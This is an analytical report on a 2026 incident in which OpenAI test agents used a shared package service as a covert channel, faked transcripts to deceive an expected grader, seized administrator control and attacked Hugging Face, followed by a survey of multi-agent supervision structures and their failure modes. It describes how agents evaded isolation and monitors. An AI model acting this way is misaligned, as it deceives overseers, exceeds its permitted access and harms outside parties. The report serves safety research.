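The agents still needed software packages, which they got from one internal service. Each agent could see traces of other agents' use of the service and leave traces of its own. According to OpenAI, agents first exchanged messages this way in May, and they needed only the ordinary access that came with the job, not a security flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists unauthorized channels and shared infrastructure among the elements of the incident.

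A diagram of permitted messages would have shown 1,200 agents with no links between them, but the service they shared made links possible between all 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs of agents.

Separating agents does little to stop one of them from discovering something dangerous, but it limits how many can use the discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular way to cheat. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, whether or not they can communicate. On average, 1.2 agents will have it if they are isolated, but all 1,200 may have it within hours if they share a message board.

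The agents' behavior also had common causes before they communicated. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. Copies of a model tend to produce the same ideas. One agent set up a message board, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, set up the one that most agents came to use. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents seemed to understand very terse messages at once, possibly because the sender and the reader were nearly identical.

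Many agents also had the same problem, a task that none of OpenAI's models has ever solved. The test has 198 such tasks out of 898, and some are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### From a request for help to a division of labor

The agent that founded the main board concluded that its task was impossible and posted a first message asking for ideas. Within an hour, an agent suggested a way to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

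This should have been enough to cheat. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, to see how they got the answer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Wijk and colleagues say the agents could have earned full marks just by submitting the answers they had. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days to deceive the grader they expected. The founder passed this belief to its successor in its notes. Like the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted, the claim was plausible, came from an authoritative source, and was hard for any agent to test.

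The successor had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], after the name it used on the board. It set up several projects to search for ways to fool the grader and assigned them to other agents, many of which passed parts of the work on to others. When active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board.

The agents developed rules like those in Cursor's and Cognition's teams. Shared items had an owner, an agent could post a hold or a veto, and certain files were supposed to have only one writer at a time. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, asking in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned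 and thanked it.

Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and triggered an action nobody wanted, after which some agents began signing messages cryptographically. Agents also asked one another to run experiments that could ruin their own runs. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, just before one agent warned the rest to stop a particular experiment. No other five-minute period for hours before or after had as many stoppages. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. If it was, a single bad idea disabled several runs that OpenAI was counting as separate measurements.

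The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 11, one agent obtained internal data from the company, and others did the same. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents wanting to learn how the grader worked. In their sample of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, software classified learning about the grader as the main motive for about 60 and looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30, though the two are hard to separate.

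### Whether removing one coordinator would have stopped the rest

A share of 10% understates PHASEONE[big]'s reach, because other agents passed its assignments on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. At least one project also seems to have depended on PHASEONE[big]. An effort to observe the grader had mostly stopped after the first day, and resumed only when PHASEONE[big] appointed new owners and had them recruit volunteers.

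But PHASEONE[big] was not a leading coordinator of the attack. The founder of the board had already drawn attention to Hugging Face on the morning of July 9, around the time PHASEONE[big] arrived. By July 11, PHASEONE[big]'s share of assignments had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators became more active. Of the 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, only 25 appear to have joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labor. Most of the others seem to have read about the attack and joined without being told to.

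The incident came close to testing, by accident, whether an attack by a team of agents would continue without its leading coordinators. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. By that point, all 11 agents that the investigators' software had ranked as the most important coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents taking more private data and source code that day and the next, until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. By then, another agent had become an important coordinator. The effect of losing the coordinators can't be isolated, because many ordinary participants disappeared at the same moment and the attack had found little that helped with the grader.

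So removing only PHASEONE[big] probably would not have stopped the attack, though removing it on July 9 might have changed the direction of the earlier projects. A proper test would rerun the agents several times in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without the coordinator. Outside researchers can't run this test because OpenAI has deactivated and locked away the main model.

The evidence about removing the message board is better. Agents had used an earlier board on the same service, and OpenAI wiped it on July 6 when it rebuilt the service. The first of the new agents started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and agents were leaving messages again by 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later. OpenAI had trained the research model while the older channels existed, and its later review found that the model had learned in training to use improvised channels. As long as the agents shared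 that habit and a service, they could replace both a lost leader and a lost board.

### The warnings, by date

| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to the shared service for the first time | OpenAI reports none |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | OpenAI reports none |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not say what the team did |
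| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity, and responders trace it to agents in an ExploitGym test that are using the service as a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and restricts access |
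| July 7 | | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents start a new message board | OpenAI reports none |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
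| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The two companies compare evidence and connect the cases |

The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role publicly.

On June 27, two weeks before the attack, responders already knew the most important fact, that agents in supposedly separate runs were exchanging messages. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. Eight days later, responders to the outage found a serious compromise of the service and repaired it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. At least two groups of staff had seen it by then, one in late May and one in late June. OpenAI does not say whether they tried to tell anyone more senior.

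Because of this gap, OpenAI treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software, closed the known weaknesses, and restarted the tests two days later. Communication between agents in different runs would have called for a different response, such as giving each run its own copy of the service or finding out why the agents were looking for one another.

OpenAI reports no further alert until July 19, 12 days after the restart. Agents triggered that alert by interfering with OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack only from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's separate records were valuable. It had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and its own investigation had turned up an address belonging to OpenAI.

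This account of the response comes entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues agreed to leave the company's investigation process, safeguards and remedies out of their study, so nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of who knew what in May and June.

### One point of failure or several weak layers

The shared service was close to a single point of failure for the separation between agents. However tightly OpenAI sealed each agent's environment, the agents could still reach each other through the service, because all of them had to use it. Some agents also passed files through outside websites once they had internet access, so the service was not the only route between them.

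Oversight failed at several points. The monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the people who read it let the test continue. The rebuild fixed the software but left the agents' shared channel available in another form. OpenAI's program for monitoring models' written reasoning focused on internal coding work and did not cover these tests. The safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were off during the tests.

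OpenAI has since tried some of the missing layers on records of the incident. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run OpenAI tested. In a new test, OpenAI's product software and instructions cut the models' tendency to break into systems to less than 1% of its former level in some cases. These results are early, and OpenAI was testing its own tools, knowing what to look for. If even one result is roughly right, though, a single working layer could have prevented the attack or cut it short, which means that no one layer's failure was enough by itself to let the attack run its course.

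The agents were another layer that failed. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account. But a typical agent reasoned that its task was impossible, then continued: "peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. If 1,200 agents had each independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. Their silence had common causes. Most ran on the same model, some saw no way to reach a person, and some reported problems to the message board as if it were the authority.

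The failures in the human layers probably had a common cause as well, which was the assumption that a test run was contained. That assumption made it reasonable to switch safeguards off, to monitor tests less closely than products, and perhaps to let the test continue on June 27. The incident is therefore best described as a failure of several weak layers that relied on the same assumption. OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents. "Rare" is hard to accept, because in May an agent with a task it couldn't complete had already left a note for others, and after the rebuild the agents started again in less than a day.

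### Investigators who relied on one of the models

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to cover, many of them millions of tokens long. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months. To get through the material in time, Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. This used around $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The analysis agents often managed large trees of subagents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages.

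The investigators acknowledge that the analysis agents had much worse judgment than human researchers and made mistakes that took a while to catch, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent on the same model review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the offending agent had approval from the message board.

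They noticed no lying by GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could not rule it out and doubt they would have detected it. They also worried that reading so many transcripts about agents cooperating to break the rules might make the model more inclined to do the same.

Some of the investigators' findings depend less on the model than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes largely from a plain text search for transcripts that mention the board, and they used fixed text patterns to sort the messages by type. The figure of 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications, and the 10% share of assignments comes from another automated classification, which the investigators call uncertain. Claims about motives and deception are the most vulnerable to the model's errors, because an overly charitable reading of the transcripts would distort them first.

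The data became much more complete during the work. OpenAI selected a first set of about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the final set, the analysis agents took 100 random messages and identified the likely author of 99. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. More human reading, or a second analysis with another company's model, would be a useful check on the rest.

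### OpenAI's remedies and what they depend on

OpenAI no longer lets test runs use the package service. Risky runs now execute inside virtual machines, with one set of network limits around each machine and an independent set around the whole cluster. These runs can get material from the internet only through a service that stores copies of web pages. Agents can therefore no longer communicate through the package service, but many runs could again depend on one shared service. Whether agents can leave traces in the new service for others to read matters as much as whether they can escape through it.

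OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, with the goal of covering every run in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is still developing a fully automatic stop for when nobody answers.

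Under this rule, a run could continue for about an hour after the monitor flags it. On July 11, about 80 minutes passed between the first theft of internal data from Hugging Face and a rapid rise in the number of attackers, so an hour might be just short enough. But the rule depends entirely on the monitor. If it misses the sign, no page goes out and the run isn't paused. The monitor reads records that agents in this incident worked hard to falsify. At least 96 transcripts contained faked actions or results, all apparently small tests, although OpenAI says no attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

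The monitoring depends on people's patience with false alarms. If OpenAI runs 10,000 tests a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff have ten false alarms a day to clear, each within 30 minutes. They may start to dismiss alarms too quickly, or researchers may press for a less sensitive monitor.

OpenAI is writing a central incident response protocol that defines which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. This directly addresses the failure to combine what different staff knew in May, June and July, but it also makes the central group's judgment more important. If that group mistakes a case for an ordinary security fault, as the responders to the July outage did, local staff may wait for its decision instead of acting. Perrow's dilemma about where authority should sit applies here. One partial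 answer is to let anyone on call stop a run but require the central group to approve its restart. OpenAI's plan partly does this by giving paged responders the option of ending an experiment.

OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests across the company by task, type of work or type of agent. The tool can stop only the runs it can find, so it will need an accurate list of what is running. By July 23, staff had reported that every run of the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped another version that had been getting little use. Anyone who relied on the tool to confirm that everything had stopped would not see an error in the list.

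OpenAI plans to have its own models test its defenses continually. They can search far more often than human testers and may well find weaknesses that people miss. But they are likely to share some blind spots with the models they are guarding against, and the tests need considerable access to the systems they examine. Stopping a group of agents doesn't remove what it left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left on the package service and used them to regain administrator control.

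## Supervision structures and what each depends on

OpenAI's remedies combine a monitoring program, staff who can stop a run, and network limits around the agents. Other developers choose from similar measures, most of which fall under six structures. Each structure depends on some component that can fail. A check "fails closed" if its failure stops the work, and "fails open" if the work continues unchecked.

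| Structure | What it sees | What it can stop | What it depends on | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator checks its workers | The workers' reports and the original request | A worker or its result | The orchestrator | Work halts if it crashes and continues if it checks badly |
| A separate supervisor agent watches the team | The steps that a filter selects | Whatever its developer lets it stop | The filter and the supervisor's model | Work usually continues |
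| Cases escalate through tiers | At each tier, what the tier below sends up | A risky answer | The lowest tier's decision to escalate | Work continues with the lower tier's answer |
| Peers check one another | Each other's messages and files | A result the group rejects | Differences between the peers' errors | Work continues, with apparent agreement |
| A person approves key actions | The requests that software sends for approval | Those actions | The person's attention | Work halts if the person is away and continues if the person approves by habit |
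| Limits outside the agents | Time, spending and numbers, but not content | Anything over the limit | The platform that counts and enforces | Depends on the platform's default |

Some rows give two outcomes because a checker can fail to respond or give the wrong answer. A developer can set the software to wait for a checker that doesn't respond. No setting helps when a checker approves something it should have rejected, because the software receives the same signal as it would for a correct approval.

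Many of the controls below come from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. It follows a 2025 Gradient Institute report in which Reid and colleagues analyzed how teams fail but left remedies aside. The 2025 report's premise was that a team of individually safe agents can still be unsafe. Inspecting each agent separately is therefore not enough, and someone has to test the team together with its supervision.

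### The orchestrator checks its workers

An orchestrator has to read its workers' results anyway, so making it the checker adds little work. It can reject a result, assign the job to another worker, or stop a worker. It has a much harder time checking its own plan. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate check of the final result against the user's original request.

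Ordinary software can take over part of the checking. In one example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot instead has to fill in a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent asks for those details before it buys anything.

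A program can enforce such a form even if the orchestrator is careless, so this small part of the check fails closed. But the developer has to design a form for each kind of handoff, and a form detects only missing or impossible values. If the chatbot had guessed the wrong airport, the form would accept it.

### A separate supervisor agent

A separate supervisor watches the team but does none of its work. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built one called SupervisorAgent, which developers can add to an existing team. Their software intercepts every step that an agent takes. Asking a language model to judge each step would cost too much, so a simple filter without a language model decides which steps the supervisor sees. In their main test, the filter selected a step in any of these cases:

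- a worker had sent its final report;
- a tool or a piece of code had returned an error;
- the agent had made the same tool call five times in a row, or had completed another eight steps;
- the text returned to the agent was longer than 3,000 characters.

The filter approves by default any step it does not select. For a selected step, the supervisor receives the team's task, the agent's own task, its recent actions and a summary of the latest one. When checking for wasted effort, the supervisor also receives the whole team's record. It can approve the step, add a hint, replace the text the agent is about to read, or have another agent verify a fact, but it has no command for stopping an agent.

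The main test ran a team using GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The team answered 50.9% of the questions both with and without the supervisor. The supervisor cut average token use per question by 29.7%, from about 528,000 to 371,000. The second figure includes the supervisor's own use, about 15% of the total. The average time per question rose by 37%, from 234 to 321 seconds, almost entirely because the supervisor was shortening long texts. When it didn't shorten them, the team took 236 seconds but saved only 16% of the tokens.

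These results mainly show that a supervisor can save money, and there is weaker evidence that it prevents errors. When Lin and colleagues switched off the error-correction function, the success rate fell to 47.9%, a difference of about five questions. On the 30 questions that used the most tokens, the full supervisor raised the score by two questions, from 40.0% to 46.7%. Chance could easily explain either difference.

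One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether the supervisor caused a team's success. The task is to name the meat mentioned in a story on a harness maker's website, given the story's date and a picture of dogs wearing the harnesses. The unsupervised team searched the website of RC Pets, the wrong brand, and gave up. The supervised team was paging through the blog of the right brand, Ruffwear, when the supervisor told it to search by date instead. It then found the story, which mentions bacon. The hint probably saved time, but the account of the run includes no intervention that corrected the brand, and the filter does not check for that kind of error.

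Lin and colleagues describe three ways the supervisor itself can fail, including losing or inventing details when it shortens a text. This was especially a problem in one framework where single texts exceeded 200,000 characters. The shortened version replaces the original, so the agent cannot tell what is missing.

The supervisor can also repeat advice that has failed to get an agent out of a loop. To prevent an endless exchange, the software allows at most two such interventions per subtask. This cap doesn't apply to error corrections or shortened texts. The agent can still keep looping after the second hint.

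The third weakness is that the filter is less suited to the errors stronger models make. Weaker models constantly trigger the supervisor with obvious mistakes, such as badly formatted tool calls, but stronger models make subtler errors in logic, which the filter may miss. If the forecasting worker in the bicycle team converts euros to dollars twice, the code runs without an error and returns a short number, so the filter would let the step pass. The supervisor would receive the figure in the worker's final report, but its job at that point is to condense the report.

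Supervision can also depend on the supervised agents following an instruction to call the supervisor. Lin and colleagues tested this arrangement in a framework called AWorld, where they offered SupervisorAgent as a service and told the agents to use it at certain points. On the same 30 questions, the agent team scored 36.7%, compared with 23.3% with no supervisor and 30.0% with AWorld's own checking agent. It used about 45% more tokens than the team with no supervisor, so supervision does not always save money.

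### Cases that escalate through tiers

In a hospital, a nurse may assess a patient first and call a physician or a specialist if the case looks serious. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a team of agents on this pattern. One agent recruits medical roles for a case, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each recruited agent reports a risk level, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasons, and whether to escalate the case. The case moves to the next tier if any agent in the current tier calls for escalation, or if the tier agrees to escalate after discussion. The higher tier can refuse the case and return it with feedback. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives the answer.

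This saves the upper tiers for difficult cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team chose the intended action in 62.0% of medical triage cases, while the best alternatives scored 57.1%. It gave appropriate responses to 64.6% of a set of risky medical requests, compared with 60.6% for a team of debating agents. Both tests measure answers to set questions, so they don't show how well tiers would control agents that act on their own.

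A later version of the paper measures how often the tiers fix individual agents' mistakes. The team reached the right answer despite up to 24% of individual agents' errors, so about three quarters of those errors survived even in the best case. The tiers also overruled agents that had been right, at a rate below 8.4%.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how good the agents are. Suppose that the tiers correct 24% of wrong opinions and spoil 8.4% of right ones. If an agent is wrong with probability e, the tiers improve on it only if

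0.24e > 0.084(1 − e),

which requires e to be above about 26%. An agent that is wrong 40% of the time gains about 4.6 percentage points, but one that is wrong 10% of the time loses about 5.2. The two published rates are extremes that may come from different tests, so the 26% is only an illustration. It does suggest that developers should remeasure the benefit of a tiered team whenever they change to a better model.

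Kim, Jeong and colleagues removed one tier at a time and concluded that the first tier is the most important because the score fell most without it. However, the first tier had three agents and the third had only one, so part of the difference may come from removing more agents. Better evidence for their conclusion is that putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, and the reverse order did worse.

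A specialist sees only what the lower tiers send up, so even an excellent one cannot catch a danger that every first-tier agent overlooks. The higher tier can also refuse a case that a lower tier flags. The team recruits no new agents during a case, so if the recruiting agent put no one in the next tier, the case cannot be escalated. In each of these situations, the team still gives an answer.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also planted agents told to rate risks as low, justify inaction and resist escalation. The team's safety score fell as they added more of these agents, but it stayed above the scores of two other medical teams tested the same way.

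### Peers that check one another

Peer checking needs no one in charge, so it has no obvious single point of failure. Each agent sees what the others share and can reject a result if the software requires its agreement. The drawback is that agents have to read each other's work. The protection depends on the agents making different mistakes, and agents built on similar models often make the same ones.

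Peers can also turn a mistake into apparent evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

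Running the agents on different models was not enough to stop the error. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have helped more. Reid and colleagues also suggest assigning one agent to argue against the others. This adds delay, and an agent that has to object will sometimes object to correct work. The AI Village group also had no one with the authority to settle the question. Peer checking removes the central component that can fail, but it may leave nobody able to stop the team.

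### A person who approves key actions

A human approver can apply knowledge that no agent has, and can refuse a payment or an email before it goes out. However, the agents have to wait for each decision, and the approver has to be paid. If the approver goes home, the software can hold every request until morning, but an overloaded approver tends to let requests through without checking them properly.

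Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate the number one person can manage with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = (time an agent can work alone / time the person spends on it) + 1.

If each agent works for 20 minutes between approvals and each approval takes four minutes, one person can handle requests from at most 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. Even that leaves the person no rest and assumes that requests never bunch together. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, requests wait an average of four minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, and 36 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. As the queue grows, the reviewer is more tempted to read faster.

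Large teams are far beyond this range. Cursor's browser project reached about 1,000 saved changes per hour. At two minutes per change, reviewing them all would have required about 33 people working without a break.

Reviewers' attention also limits supervision. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias, in which reviewers trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view, and decision fatigue, in which repeated requests make approval a reflex. They don't measure either effect in agent teams, but researchers have long studied both. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events the aid failed to mention, and followed its wrong advice even when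 accurate instruments contradicted it.

When harmful requests are rare, a reviewer who approves everything out of habit can look competent. If one request in 200 is harmful, that reviewer is right 99.5% of the time. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend planting known errors among the requests, as in fault injection, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The test needs a fair number of planted errors to be informative. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

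They also advise each organization to set a maximum load per reviewer and track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them, and how often reviewers decline them. If the load exceeds the limit, the software should slow the agents, pause the less important ones, or bring in more reviewers. Reviewers need the authority to stop an agent or undo its actions, not just to decline a single request.

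Sending fewer requests helps if software selects the right ones. Reversible, low-risk actions can go through automatically. For the rest, asking a person only when an agent is unsure can miss high-risk cases. In tests by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, requests for human review often came with high confidence, and when confidence was above 0.90, the team had mostly judged the risk high or critical.

The same study gives some evidence that a person's judgment is worth waiting for. When clinicians gave the tiered team feedback, its accuracy on triage cases rose from 40% to 60%. But the team had scored 62% on the triage test without any clinician, so the cases in the clinician study were probably harder or chosen differently, and the gain may not apply to ordinary cases.

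### Limits outside the agents, and the example of shutdown

A platform can stop a team once it has run for an hour, spent a hundred dollars or started twenty agents, without understanding anything the agents write. These limits are cheap to enforce and, unlike human supervision, don't weaken with fatigue. But they stop useful jobs as readily as runaway ones, and they don't prevent harm that a team does before reaching a limit.

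They are mainly useful as a backup, such as during a shutdown. Suppose an orchestrator has started five workers and each worker has started three more agents, making 21 agents in all. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which the person responsible needs to give only one order to stop. The orchestrator passes the order to the agents it started, and they pass it on in turn.

This control depends on the orchestrator exactly when the orchestrator may be in trouble. If it crashes before passing on the order, the other 20 agents continue, with no agent in charge of them. The workers are weak links too. If the orchestrator and each of the five workers independently fail to pass on the order 2% of the time, the chance that some agents keep running is

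1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%.

Reid and colleagues list two kinds of backup. Each agent can have a time limit, after which it stops automatically. With a 30-minute limit, agents that started at random times would run for another 15 minutes on average after the orchestrator crashed. The platform can also cap the number of agents, their request rate and the resources they use.

Neither a time limit nor a population cap is enough on its own. If each of the 15 agents at the bottom can start three more just before its time runs out, there will be 45 after half an hour and 135 after an hour, all within their individual limits. A cap of 25 agents stops this growth, but the team could still keep 25 running forever by replacing expired agents. The developer can prevent this by giving every new agent the same deadline as the agent that started it. The whole team then stops within 30 minutes and can use at most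 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 agent-hours. A fixed budget for the whole task has a similar effect.

These backups must run outside the component they back up. If the orchestrator's own program runs the timers, a crash stops both the shutdown order and the timers. If the platform runs them, they keep working when only the orchestrator crashes. If the orchestrator has a 2% chance of failing to pass on the order and the timers have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.02%.

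Developers can also make workers stop by default, for example by requiring each one to get a new permit from the orchestrator every five minutes to keep running. If the orchestrator failed, the whole team would then stop within five minutes. However, a short network fault would also stop healthy workers, and the permits would not protect against an orchestrator that still runs but gives bad orders.

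These structures all depend on one organization controlling every agent. A shutdown order may have no effect on a supplier's agent, and the platform's timer does not apply to it. Reid and colleagues argue that as agents begin to deal with other companies' agents, more of the necessary controls are outside any one company's power and depend on shared rules.

### Perrow's argument about authority

Each structure gives someone the authority to act, but Perrow argued that there is no good place to put this authority in a system that is both tightly coupled and has complex interactions. Tight coupling means that a fault spreads before people can confer, so everyone has to respond immediately in a way decided beforehand. This requires central authority and strict procedures. But when interactions are complex, procedures often don't cover the failure, and the people nearest to it need local authority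 so that they are free to investigate and try things.

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Central authority (a dam) | Both are necessary, and they conflict (a nuclear plant) |
| Loose coupling | Either can work (most manufacturing) | Local authority (a university) |

Suppose the bicycle maker's agents order parts within seconds of a new forecast, and the forecast suddenly doubles. A central rule that blocks all orders after such a jump will prevent a disastrous purchase if the forecast is wrong. But if the forecast doubled because a large employer just ordered bicycles for its staff, and only the sales agent knows this, the same rule will leave the factory short of frames. If each agent may instead decide for itself whether a jump is genuine, a bad order can go out before anyone compares the agents' reasons.

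Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of what they called high reliability organizations. These were aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which worked under great pressure with few serious accidents. On a carrier, decisions mostly follow rank in quiet periods. When aircraft are landing, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that central and local authority can coexist because long training and shared stories give everyone the same assumptions, so people acting separately still decide much as those in charge would want.

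Researchers disagree about how far this answers Perrow. The organizations may be safe partly because they are more loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues made this point about air traffic control. Similarly, a carrier pilot who cannot land can usually circle and try again. Carriers also practice constantly, at a cost few companies would accept.

Perrow's dilemma is weaker for agents that can be paused. A reactor produces heat even after operators shut it down, so they have to keep acting while they work out what happened. A team of agents can often stop mid-task, save its state and resume hours later. The central authority can order the pause at once and then consult whoever knows the local facts. A developer can also copy the saved state and test a different repair on each copy.

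Pausing stops only the software, though. Customers keep waiting, prices change, and a payment that has left the company does not come back. A pause must also reach every agent, because stopping only a worker that holds a lock may leave the others worse off. Perrow's conflict therefore remains mostly for fast, irreversible actions, which are the best candidates for a person's approval.

The high-reliability reply applies less completely to AI agents. A developer can easily give them shared assumptions, since a thousand agents can receive the same instructions in a second. But the instructions may be wrong, and copies of one model lack the varied experience that helps a crew notice this. Developers can also let any agent stop the work, as the junior sailor could. However, if 300 agents each raise one false alarm every hundred days, the team will stop needlessly three times a day on average.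 A right to object is also useful only if agents use it. In the July incident, none of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined tried to alert a person.

### Sagan's argument that redundancy can cause accidents

The high-reliability researchers regarded redundancy as one of the main reasons for these organizations' success. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that backups had sometimes created new dangers.

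One of his cases concerns the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. To guard against false alarms, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber in the air nearby, whose crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles away, with four hydrogen bombs on board. Had it hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

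Sagan later described three ways redundancy can backfire. Extra parts make a system more complex and can interact with the parts they protect. People may neglect a duty because they expect someone else to do it. An organization that feels safer may take more risks, for example by working faster.

The first applies directly to software. SupervisorAgent can replace what an agent reads, so its mistakes become mistakes in the work. Copying makes this worse because copies of one faulty supervisor may run beside a thousand teams at once.

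Human reviewers may relax when they know that three automated checks have already approved an action. It is less clear whether agents behave this way, but a language model may check less thoroughly if its instructions mention another reviewer. A developer could test this by giving the same checker the same errors with and without that mention.

The people who run a team may give its agents more freedom after adding a monitor, which can outweigh the monitor's benefit. Suppose a new monitor stops 80% of harmful actions, and the company responds by letting its agents take six times as many risky ones. The harm that gets through is then 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 times what it was before the monitor. A comparison of two supervision structures can miss this effect if it holds the agents' freedom constant.

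A second checker is easier to test in software than in the systems that Sagan studied. A developer can run the same tasks thousands of times with and without the checker, plant faults in each version, and remove the checker if it does more harm than good. The Air Force could not run such a comparison for the bomber at Thule. How reliable the results are depends on how closely the test imitates the real setting, and agents that can tell they are being tested may behave differently.
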